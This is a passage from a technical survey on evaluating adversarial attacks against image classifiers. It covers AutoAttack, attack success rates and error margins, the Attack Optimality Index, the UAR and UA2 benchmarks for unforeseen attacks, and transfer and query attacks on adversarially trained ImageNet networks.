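Here z_y is the score of the correct class, max z_i is the highest score of any other class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the formula gives −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. After the multiplication, it gives −400/800, which is also −0.5. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that targets a chosen class.

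Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported in nearly every case, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

Later attacks have found little that AutoAttack missed on adversarially trained networks. For 11 of the CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, the designers also ran the MultiTargeted attack, which fooled the networks on only one to 13 more images out of 10,000. A new attack that beat AutoAttack by several points on one of these networks would be remarkable, and its inventors should first check that their images stay within the perturbation limit. Larger gains are possible on the few listed defences whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack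 lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since that is a sign of masked gradients.

The number of passes AutoAttack uses depends on the target, because it stops attacking an image once the image is broken. In the L-infinity tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used 192 passes per image on a held-out network that kept no accuracy and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8%. A single new attack with 2,000 passes per image therefore uses far fewer than AutoAttack does on the most robust networks. Besides comparing total accuracy, an experimenter can run the new attack on the images that survive AutoAttack. If it breaks some of them, it may be worth adding to the ensemble even if it is weaker overall.

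Some papers shorten AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the runs from 100 steps to 40, which gives accuracies about 0.5 points above those on the leaderboard. The paper uses the same shortened attack on all the defences it tests. But a new attack that beat the shortened version by 0.3 points would probably still be weaker than standard AutoAttack.

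### The objection to the 8/255 setting

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are unrealistically strong, because a simple detector notices them. Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns, and then uses a standard classifier to tell altered images from originals. They count an attack as successful only if the altered image fools the network and also escapes the detector:

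success under detection = attack success rate × share of altered images that the detector misses

AutoAttack fooled the CIFAR-10 network on every image, but one version of the detector, which took only the images as input, caught all the altered ones, so the attack's success rate under detection was 0%. Carlini and Wagner's attack also fooled the network every time, and the detector missed 42.7% of its images. The detector missed 53.3% of the images from DeepFool, which also looks for a small change.

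Their second objection concerns image size. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 pixels across, the detector missed 11.0% of AutoAttack's images. At 64 pixels it missed 4.3%, while the share of DeepFool's images it missed fell only from 53.0% to 48.3%. They conclude that results on small images like those in CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger ones. In a 2024 revision, Lorenz and colleagues add that people can also spot AutoAttack's changes.

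The experiments give good reason not to treat a RobustBench score as a measure of practical security, but weaker reason to replace AutoAttack when comparing attacks. The same detector also caught every image from FGSM and PGD, so the problem is using the full allowance of 8/255, which AutoAttack is not penalized for using. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack stop near the smallest change that works, and a tiny change was enough because the network had no adversarial training. On an adversarially trained network, these two attacks would need larger changes, which might be easier to detect. AutoAttack was also not adapted to evade the detector. If evading a detector is part of the attacker's task, the threat model should include that, and every attack in the comparison should be designed to do it.

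*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) avoids AutoAttack partly because of this criticism and partly because the attack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 0.1 accuracy. The study used FGSM and PGD instead, to keep some differences between the models visible. That makes sense for ranking mostly undefended classifiers, but when ranking attacks, it is better to use more robust targets.

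### Two success rates and their margins of error

"Attack success rate" has two common meanings. The network from Mądry and colleagues classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 4,404 are still correct after AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore broke 4,310 images. As a share of the images that the network had right to begin with, the success rate is

(87.14 − 44.04) / 87.14 = 49.5%

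As a share of all images that end up wrong, it is

100 − 44.04 = 55.96%

The second figure includes 1,286 images that the network got wrong without any attack. The formula used by Cinà and colleagues counts these as successes that needed a change of size zero, so it gives 55.96%.

Either rate ranks attacks on one network in the same order, provided that all of them are tested on the same images. Comparing a 49.5% from one paper with a 55.96% from another would suggest a difference of 6.5 points, although both figures here describe the same AutoAttack result. The choice of rate can also reverse the order of two defences. The network with a proven guarantee on RobustBench has 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack. The attack broke only 27.0% of the images that this network had classified correctly, so by that rate it looks more robust than the network from Mądry and colleagues,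 but it looks less robust by total error, which is 67.36%. Reporting clean accuracy and accuracy under attack together avoids the ambiguity.

The number of test images limits how precise these figures can be. If a share p of n randomly chosen images survives, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. For p = 44.04%:

| Images | Standard error | 95% margin |
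|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.57 points | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.50 points | ±1.0 point |

Researchers often use the smaller number of images to save time. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images at several perturbation limits. With that many images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The attack's failures add a separate error, which always raises the measured accuracy.

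Running both attacks on the same images makes a comparison much more precise than these margins suggest, because the images that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, cancel out. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, attack A alone breaks 12 and attack B alone breaks 4, so A leads by 0.8 percentage points. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the 16 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would happen about 8% of the time. The lead is therefore only suggestive. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, the split would be 120 to 40, which would almost never happen by chance. Papers should report how many images each attack alone broke, since readers can't work this out from the two accuracies.

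### Robustness curves and the Attack Optimality Index

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the chosen ε, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, stress. A robustness curve shows the accuracy left at every limit. To draw it, an experimenter records the smallest change d(x) with which the attack fools the network on each image x, using 0 for images that are already wrong. The height of the curve at ε is the share of images that need a larger change:

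ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / (number of images)

Suppose attack A needs changes of size 1, 2, 3 and 4 to break four images, and attack B needs 2, 2, 2 and 5. At a limit of ε = 1, A breaks one image and B none. At ε = 2, A breaks two and B three. At ε = 3, both break three, and at ε = 4, A breaks all four and B three. A paper could therefore present either attack as stronger by choosing a suitable limit.

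The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) reduces the whole curve to one number. Cinà and colleagues introduced it in *AttackBench* under the name "local optimality", and Scionis and colleagues gave it its present name. It compares an attack with a "frontier", an imaginary attack that uses the smallest change found for each image by any attack in the pool. Let ε_min be the limit at which the frontier has broken every image, and let Area be the area under a curve between 0 and ε_min. Then

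AOI(a) = (ρ(0) · ε_min − Area(a)) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − Area(frontier))

Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, and ρ(0) · ε_min is the area under the curve of an attack that causes no new errors below ε_min. The index is the amount the attack removes from this area, divided by the amount the frontier removes. It is 1 for an attack that matches the frontier and 0 for one that causes no new errors. *AttackBench* multiplies the index by 100 and averages it over several networks.

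In the example, the smallest changes are 1, 2, 2 and 4, so ε_min is 4. All four images start out correct, so the area under a curve is simply the average change, with anything above ε_min counted as ε_min:

| | Changes needed | Area up to 4 | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) = 0.857 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2.5 | (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) = 0.857 |
| Frontier | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 2.25 | 1 |

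Now a third attack, C, joins the pool and needs only 0.5, 1, 1 and 2. It is better on every image, so it becomes the frontier, and ε_min falls to 2:

| | Changes needed | Area up to 2 | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.75 | (2 − 1.75) / (2 − 1.125) = 0.286 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 5 | 2 | (2 − 2) / (2 − 1.125) = 0 |
| C | 0.5, 1, 1, 2 | 1.125 | 1 |

A's score has dropped from 0.857 to 0.286, although A still needs the same changes. B, which previously had the same score as A, now scores 0.

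Adding a third attack to the comparison can even reverse the order of the other two. For example, if attack A needs perturbations of size 1, 4 and 4 on three images and attack B needs 2, 2 and 4, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.8. Adding an attack that needs 0.5, 1 and 2 changes the scores to 0.4 for A and 0 for B, because the index then excludes everything above 2.

An AOI therefore means little without a list of the attacks in the pool. *AttackBench* stores the results of past runs and recalculates every score when a new attack improves the frontier. Its pool held 102 implementations of 20 attacks at publication, so adding one attack would usually change the scores far less than in these small examples. No attack in the pool scored 100. The best average on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm was 97.6, for the version of APGD that targets several classes in turn. Since even the best attack fails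 to find the smallest known change on some images, combining attacks should help.

### An ensemble chosen by its score

Scionis and colleagues used the index to choose such a combination. They began with seven attacks that look for the smallest change, including their own modification of APGD, which tightens ε after each success and loosens it after each failure, so it needs no separate search. They added versions with restarts and versions aimed at particular classes. A program then started with an empty ensemble and repeatedly added whichever run, or extension of a run, raised the average AOI most per extra pass. It produced ensembles with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, each extending the one before.

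The ensembles were chosen using 17 networks and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. AutoAttack works at one perturbation limit at a time, so it was run at ten limits for each network and the results were joined with straight lines. The table compares it with the 12,000-pass ensembles on the 13 held-out networks. The usual perturbation limits are 12 (L1), 0.5 (L2) and 8/255 (L-infinity) on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

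| Norm | Mean AOI × 100, ensemble | Mean AOI × 100, AutoAttack | Networks where the ensemble's AOI was at least as high | Networks where the ensemble was at least as strong at the usual limit | Mean accuracy left by the ensemble at the usual limit, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
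| L-infinity | 99.6 | 99.2 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the usual L-infinity limits. The ensemble matched or beat it in five results there, but four were ties and the fifth was a win by only two images. AutoAttack also needed fewer passes, at most 6,691 per image.

The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack under L2 comes mainly from networks that were not trained for that norm. None of the 13 held-out networks had trained for L2. Twelve had trained for L-infinity, and one had trained against changes to a limited number of values. One ImageNet network trained for L-infinity kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack's L2 version and 15.5% under the ensemble. Four of the 17 networks used to choose the ensembles had trained for L2 alone, and on those the ensemble and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.1 points, or one image. A test of whether an attack beats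 AutoAttack on L2 defences should therefore use networks trained for L2.

The comparison by AOI also favours the ensembles somewhat, because the program chose them to maximise that index and the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks, which does not include AutoAttack itself. Drawing straight lines between AutoAttack's ten results adds some error too. Where the true curve falls below a line, AutoAttack's score is too low.

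The held-out networks come from much the same sources as the other 17, so testing on them is only a partly independent check. The pool contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot fairly evaluate defences that mask their gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases.

In the same study, the ranking of defences changed considerably with the limit ε. When the 20 CIFAR-10 networks were ranked by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten L2 limits, 17 of them moved by at least five places. On ImageNet under L-infinity, all ten networks moved by at least two places. Some movement is expected because rankings at very small limits mostly reflect clean accuracy, while at very large limits nearly every network's accuracy is close to zero and a few images can change the order. But some accuracy curves also cross at limits where the networks are still well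 above zero.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a perturbation limit ε. Their Defense Optimality Index divides the area under a network's curve by the area under the curve of a hypothetical best defence, which on each image is as resistant as the most resistant network in the set. The ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under L-infinity, with 87.7 out of 100, ranked 14th of 20 under L1, with 25.5.

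## Comparing different kinds of attack by how well adversarial training withstands them

The scores so far compare attacks that share a norm and a limit. An attacker can also warp an image, add fog to it, or alter the numbers JPEG compression uses to store it, and a norm on pixel values measures such changes poorly. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues looked for a way to test networks against many kinds of attack at once. In the paper's first version, they rated each attack by the accuracy a network keeps under that attack after adversarial training against it.

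### Why a limit of 8 has no single meaning

Every attack in the study has a limit ε, but what ε limits depends on the attack. For an L-infinity attack, ε limits how many brightness levels each pixel can change. The Elastic attack moves pixels around, and ε limits the size of the shifts. The Fog attack adjusts the settings of an algorithm that draws fog, and the JPEG attack adjusts the coefficients that describe coarse and fine patterns in each small block of the image. The Elastic, Fog and JPEG attacks search by gradient steps, as PGD does, but they adjust these quantities instead of changing pixel values directly.

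The useful range of ε therefore varies greatly between attacks. In *advex-uar*, the code package for the first version, Kang, Sun and colleagues list the accuracies of networks tested against the same attack they were trained on. Accuracy was 66.9% under L-infinity at ε = 8, 57.0% under Elastic at ε = 8, 85.8% under Fog at ε = 128, and 1.1% under JPEG at ε = 2. If one paper reports 40% accuracy under fog and another reports 20% under warping, the gap may reflect only the limits used in each paper.

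### ATA and UAR

Kang and colleagues define the Adversarial Training Accuracy, ATA(A, ε), as the best accuracy that adversarially trained networks achieve under attack A at size ε. Because the best training limit is hard to guess, an experimenter trains several networks against A with different limits, attacks them all at size ε and keeps the highest accuracy. *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the work, gives an example in which accuracy under an L-infinity attack peaked at a training limit of 8. Training against larger changes gave no further protection and reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

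ATA then becomes the yardstick for other networks. The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a model M against attack A is

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack and ε₁ to ε₆ are six sizes, from mild to severe. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as networks that trained on the attack.

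For L-infinity changes on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, the six ATA values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9, which sum to 362.8. An undefended network had a UAR of 7.3, so its six accuracies summed to about 26.5 (0.073 × 362.8), a mean of 4.4%.

Dividing by ATA adjusts for how hard each attack is to withstand after training. A network with a mean accuracy of 30% would score about 50 against L-infinity but 40 against Fog, because networks trained against Fog withstand it better than networks trained against L-infinity withstand that attack. The formula also gives most weight to small changes. The three smallest L-infinity sizes account for 242.9 of the 362.8 points in the ATA total, so a network that matched ATA at those sizes and failed completely at the other three would still score 67.

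### Choosing the six sizes

The L-infinity attack is the reference, with sizes that double from 1 to 32. For any other attack, the experimenter trains networks against it at a series of increasing sizes, computes ATA for each size, and picks six sizes whose ATA values roughly match those of the L-infinity attack. For the Elastic attack, these sizes were 0.25, 0.5, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

People must still be able to recognise the altered images, so someone has to look at them before setting the maximum distortion. OpenAI recommends doing this with adversarially trained networks, because an attack that is allowed a large distortion uses all of it only against a strong defence. Against an undefended network, the same attack produces images that look less distorted, so the experimenter might set the maximum too high.

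The range of sizes also has to be wide, because the attack that appears stronger at one size can be the weaker one at another. At the fourth calibrated size, Fog appears stronger than JPEG, with an ATA of 68.4% against 72.8%. At the fifth, JPEG appears stronger, with an ATA of 34.8% against 67.9% for Fog.

### Fog and JPEG before and after training

The table gives the ATA values for ResNet-50, a standard image network. The last column gives the mean accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 over the same six sizes, calculated from its UAR scores. The undefended network was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its score against L-infinity was lower than the 7.3 above.

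| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Mean ATA | Undefended mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 59.4% | 1.1% |
| L-infinity | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 60.5% | 1.6% |
| Gabor (striped noise) | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 | 61.5% | 3.0% |
| L2 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 | 72.6 | 59.1 | 19.9 | 66.6% | 4.4% |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 67.1% | 16.7% |
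| L1 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 67.5% | 13.6% |
| Snow | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 | 68.2% | 8.1% |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 74.9% | 11.8% |

At the largest size, training against Fog leaves 64.7% accuracy, while training against JPEG leaves 1.1%, about the same as guessing among 100 classes. The Fog limit quadruples from the fourth size to the sixth, but accuracy falls by only 3.7 points. A network can apparently learn to classify images through this kind of fog after enough training on it. For JPEG, either the attack at the largest size is too strong for any ResNet-50 to resist or the training failed, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which.

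JPEG and Fog differ much less on the undefended network. Average accuracy there is 1.1% under JPEG and 11.8% under Fog, so both attacks usually succeed. Fog does more damage to this network than L1 or Elastic, although it is the weakest attack in the table after adversarial training. Elastic rises from weakest on the undefended network to fifth strongest of eight after training. The four strongest attacks rank in the same order with and without adversarial training.

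Small differences in mean ATA matter little. The experimenters chose the sizes to make the ATA values similar, so a difference of a point or two may only reflect how closely they matched them. Fog stands out because they could not match its values at the top of the range.

The absolute accuracies also depend on the type of attack. Both training and testing used targeted attacks, with the wrong class picked at random. Accuracies would probably have been lower with untargeted attacks.

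### How far protection carries over

To test whether training against one attack protects against others, the team trained 48 networks, one for each of the eight attacks at each of the six sizes. They then ran every attack on every network, using 200 steps per attack. During training, they used 10 steps, or 30 for Elastic, and drew the size of each change at random from zero to the limit.

Adversarial training worked well against the attack used in training. For every attack, the best network scored above 80, and often above 90. Protection against other attacks was weaker. A network trained against Elastic at size 8 scored 91 against Elastic but 31 against L-infinity. At size 2 the scores were 68 and 37, so training against stronger Elastic warping slightly reduced protection against L-infinity pixel changes. With L1 training, by contrast, both scores rose as the training limit quadrupled,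 from 70 to 87 against L1 and from 50 to 59 against L-infinity.

OpenAI's *Transfer of adversarial robustness between perturbation types* (2019), an earlier study with 32 attacks of five types, also found that robustness to one type may not carry over to another and can even reduce robustness to the other.

The team called their benchmark ImageNet-UA and summarised each network by its mean UAR, the average over the six attacks other than L-infinity and L2. An undefended network scored 14.0. Training against L-infinity at a limit of 4 raised this to 42.3, but heavier training lowered it again:

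| Training attack and limit | Clean accuracy | UAR against L-infinity | UAR against L2 | Mean UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

The L2 limits look large because they combine changes across all 150,528 colour values of a 224-pixel image. A limit of 2,400, spread evenly, allows a change of about 6 brightness levels per value.

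A training limit of 16 looks better than 8 in tests that use only L-infinity attacks, but it gives a lower mean UAR. This drop is better explained by the L-infinity networks becoming specialised in L-infinity changes than by their loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Heavy training does reduce that accuracy, but the L2 network with the lowest clean accuracy in the table still has a mean UAR of 50.5.

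L2 training helped substantially against every attack except Fog. Adding a second attack to the training gave almost no improvement. Networks trained on both L-infinity and L2 changes took twice the computation and reached a mean UAR of 50.9 at best. Training on L-infinity and Elastic together protected less well against Elastic than training on Elastic alone at a moderate size.

Some defences improved the mean UAR without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a network on random blends of altered images, raised the mean UAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. The network's UAR against the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8, so the gain came entirely from the other attacks.

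### What the 2023 revision changed

Kaufmann and colleagues largely rebuilt the benchmark in October 2023. They expanded it from 100 classes to the full ImageNet, and from eight attacks to 19 outside the usual norms, 18 of them new. The core test uses eight of these. It keeps JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor but no longer includes Fog. Its new attacks include Kaleidoscope, which lays coloured polygons over the image, and Glitch, which splits the image into bars and shifts their colours.

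They also dropped ATA from the score. The new measure, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is a plain average of accuracies:

UA2 = (1/8) × sum of Acc(A, ε_A, M) over the eight core attacks

Each attack has three fixed sizes, and the main results use the middle one. Calculating this score doesn't require training a new set of networks for each attack. To check that the altered images were still recognizable, the team asked people to label them. The raters correctly labeled 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of altered ones, with a low of 80.2% for Glitch.

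L2 training again scored higher than L-infinity training. A ResNet-50 trained with an L2 limit of 5 had a UA2 of 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for one trained with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 1.6% for an undefended one. But the L2 network's whole lead comes from the JPEG attack, under which its accuracy was 39.7% and the L-infinity network's was 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity network was slightly ahead, with a mean accuracy of 10.4% to 10.2%.

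The new L-infinity results do not contradict the fall in mean UAR. UA2 rose from 6.4% to 10.0% as the training limit increased from 2/255 to 8/255, but the fall in the first version began above 8/255, and the revision did not test limits that high.

DINOv2, a large model that first learned from images without labels, had the highest UA2, about 27%, despite having no adversarial training. Under ordinary PGD, its accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% as the L-infinity limit ε rose from 2/255 to 8/255, and such insensitivity to ε is a symptom of masked gradients. The two APGD attacks in AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at every limit tested. At 4/255, they reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Since the eight core attacks all search with PGD, DINOv2 may lead on UA2 partly because PGD works badly on it.

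Mean UAR and UA2 both average over attacks, but a real attacker can choose the most effective one. The L2-trained ResNet-50 kept only 0.3% accuracy under Kaleidoscope, though people still labelled 93.0% of the attacked images correctly. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that the worst case over attacks may be more realistic where security matters. They cite an earlier benchmark with a wide range of attacks, where the best defence kept 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack.

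### The circularity inside ATA

ATA measures how much damage an attack still does to a network trained on that attack, which can differ greatly from the damage it does to a network that wasn't. For example, an attack that always pastes the same sticker in the same corner might fool every network that hadn't been trained on it, but a network could learn to ignore the sticker with a little training. ATA would then be close to clean accuracy, and the attack would be rated weak. Fog may be a milder example of this effect.

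The rating also depends on how well the training went, because failed training gives a low ATA and makes the attack look strong. The team had trouble training CIFAR-10 networks against large L1 and L2 changes and left those runs out. For JPEG at the largest size, better training might raise ATA above 1.1%, but the effect on UAR would be modest. If ATA rose to 12.9%, the figure for L-infinity, the sum of ATA values would increase from 356.2 to 368.0, and a network with a UAR of 70 against JPEG would drop to about 68.

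Changing the architecture could matter more. In the revision, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base, a newer design than ResNet-50, had 58.0% accuracy under L-infinity changes of 4/255, compared with 38.9% for the ResNet-50. Differences in training may explain part of that gap. An ATA table built from newer networks would have higher values, which would lower every existing UAR. The Attack Optimality Index has a similar weakness, since its scores change when a better attack is added to the pool.

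Attack ratings can reverse between datasets. JPEG has the lowest mean ATA on ImageNet-100, but on CIFAR-10, where Kang and colleagues used a smaller network, it has the highest of six attacks, at 73.9%. Most of this reversal comes from the choice of attack sizes, which stop at 1 on CIFAR-10 and at 2 on ImageNet-100. At the five sizes the datasets share, JPEG's ATA differs by at most 3.1 points. Elastic has the lowest mean on CIFAR-10, at 62.0%, but its ATA differs widely between the datasets even at the same size. At size 2, it is 45.4% on CIFAR-10 and 78.1% on ImageNet-100, presumably because the same shift distorts a 32-pixel image more than a 224-pixel one.

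A flaw in the attack's search is harder to detect, because training and testing use the same search. The network may learn to defeat only that search, as networks trained on FGSM did. The team repeated their tests with 50 steps instead of 200 and saw only minor differences, which suggests that the search had converged, but a different search might still find adversarial examples that this one missed.

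These problems affect ratings of attacks more than ratings of defences. UAR divides every network's accuracy against a given attack by the same number, so an error in ATA cannot change how the networks rank against that attack, though it can change how they rank by mean UAR, because ATA determines each attack's weight in the mean.

### Rating attacks on a fixed baseline

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, avoid this circularity by measuring every attack on the same ordinary network. A program generates each scene from settings such as layout, lighting and shapes, and the attacker searches for the settings that cause the largest error, rather than altering existing photographs. An attack consists of a search method and a limit on the number of tries. Its strength is the largest error it finds on that baseline network, which was trained on random scenes.

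The table shows results on one task, in which the network marks the pixels that belong to a chair and the attacker controls 13 settings. Each search had a million tries per network. Each figure is the largest error found, averaged over five training runs, so a higher figure means a more successful attack. Adam and Muon are methods for updating a network's weights, and the Muon network is the baseline.

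| Search method | Random scenes, Adam | Random scenes, Muon (baseline) | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 4.36 | 4.70 | 0.619 |
| CMA-ES | 4.13 | 4.52 | 0.072 |
| TuRBO | 4.32 | 4.44 | 1.71 |
| Differential evolution | 4.35 | 2.59 | 0.161 |
| Random sampling | 0.505 | 0.567 | 0.383 |
| DIRECT-L | 1.03 | 0.010 | 0.580 |

CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples scenes near the worst ones found so far, ranks second on the baseline but last on the adversarially trained network. That network had trained against a smaller version of CMA-ES, so its resistance is unsurprising. A ranking on the hardened network alone would have put CMA-ES below random sampling. ATA goes further and tests every attack on networks trained against that attack. Training against an attack does not always lower its rank, though. On a human pose estimation task, CMA-ES rose from fourth on the baseline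 to second on the hardened network.

Nugent and Deng also use the baseline to compare defences. They plot the worst error on each network against the strength of the attack and fit a straight line through the origin. The baseline has a slope of 1 by definition. Across four tasks, the adversarially trained networks had average slopes between 0.08 and 0.45, so their errors grew much more slowly than the baseline as attacks became stronger. The fitted line does not show some sudden failures, such as on the chair task, where the adversarially trained network's error climbed steeply once attack strength passed 4.

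How attacks rank can depend on which network is the fixed baseline. Differential evolution ranks fourth on the Muon network but a close second on the Adam network, although both networks trained on random scenes. Rating the attacks on several ordinary networks would show which differences between attacks persist from one network to another.

The method also suits this setting better than it would suit image classifiers at a fixed limit. The error here is continuous, so strong attacks need not tie on an undefended network. All the searches also explore the same set of scenes, whereas an experimenter comparing fog with JPEG changes on a fixed classifier would still have to decide how much fog is equivalent to a given JPEG change.

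## Testing attacks that cannot see inside the target model

An attacker who cannot see the target's weights can use a transfer attack, which is built on a substitute model (usually called a surrogate), or a query attack, which uses the target's answers to choose each new trial image. Researchers test both kinds on adversarially trained networks, but for years the usual "adversarially trained" targets were three networks that an attacker with full access could break easily.

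### How the two kinds of attack work

An attack that does well on its own substitute model may transfer badly to others. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, and tried them on other ImageNet networks. A ten-step gradient attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16, an older design, on only 36.5%. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The ten-step attack transferred less well because it had fitted its changes too closely to the ResNet-50.

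Transfer attacks therefore look for directions that are less peculiar to one network. MI-FGSM does this by adding momentum, a running total of past gradients:

g ← μ · g + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

Each step then follows the sign of g instead of the sign of the latest gradient.

Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel is +0.3, then +0.2, then −0.1. PGD would reverse direction at the third step, but MI-FGSM would keep going because the sum is still +0.4. Adding momentum raised the success rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%. Other attacks resize and pad the image at random before each step (input diversity, or DI), blur the gradient so that small shifts of the image matter less (TI-FGSM), or retrain the substitute briefly and attack the many versions this produces (LGV).

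Among query attacks, Square Attack needs the target's output probabilities, while SignFlip needs only its top label. SignFlip starts from a large change to the input that fools the target, then repeatedly shrinks it and flips the signs of a few randomly chosen entries.

Some attacks combine substitute models with queries to the target. BASES attacks a weighted group of substitutes and adjusts the weights according to the target's outputs. TREMBA trains a generator of adversarial changes on substitutes, then uses queries to search among the generator's outputs.

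### What a fair test fixes

For a transfer attack, the experimenter has to choose the substitute model's design and training data, and whether it has a defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, reports that between a few percent and almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the two models and the dataset. Using several substitutes at once usually helps the attack. To test a defence by transfer, Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with a substitute as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data, and also trying an adversarially trained one.

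For a query attack, the experimenter has to decide how many queries to allow and what the target returns. The default settings in *RobustBlack* allow Square and SignFlip up to 1,000 queries per image, while TREMBA can use about 4,000. BASES sends the target only about 20, but between queries it runs ten gradient steps on ten substitutes, for a total of 2,000 computations. Counting all computations together would make BASES appear to need more than Square, although a query limit would hinder it far less.

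The target's defence matters for both kinds of attack, and "adversarially trained" is not an adequate description of it.

### Three networks from 2017

Early ImageNet defences trained networks on single-step attacks, but those networks were vulnerable to adversarial images made on ordinarily trained networks. Ensemble adversarial training addressed this by making some of its training images on other networks that were pre-trained and fixed. It still used single-step attacks, but the network being trained could not weaken the ones made on other networks by distorting its own gradients.

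In 2017, researchers trained three ImageNet networks this way: Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, which use the Inception v3 design, and IncRes-v2ens, which uses Inception-ResNet v2. IncRes-v2ens misclassified 20.2% of unaltered images and 27.0% of images altered by the worst of a set of attacks transferred from networks not used in its training. An ordinary network of the same design had error rates of 19.6% and 44.4%.

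IncRes-v2ens was also a baseline in the NIPS contest, where attackers could not query the defences. It ranked first among 70 defences in the first development round, and after its designers published the weights, most of the final defences built on it. The three networks were convenient targets for new transfer attacks because they were public, resisted the transfer attacks of the time well, and belonged to the same Inception family as the usual substitutes.

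Attacks that cannot see inside the target soon succeeded against the three adversarially trained networks on most images. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 82% against eight defences, using images made with only ordinary networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) tests on the three networks and shortens their description to "adversarially trained models". In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), an attack using four substitute models succeeds against them on 87% to 91% of images. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports success rates of 92.8% to 98.5% against "adversarially trained models", which were the same networks, by then seven years old.

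### Why resisting transferred images is a weaker property

A transfer attacker tries one or a few images, chosen without any knowledge of the target model, so the attack can easily miss changes that would fool that model.

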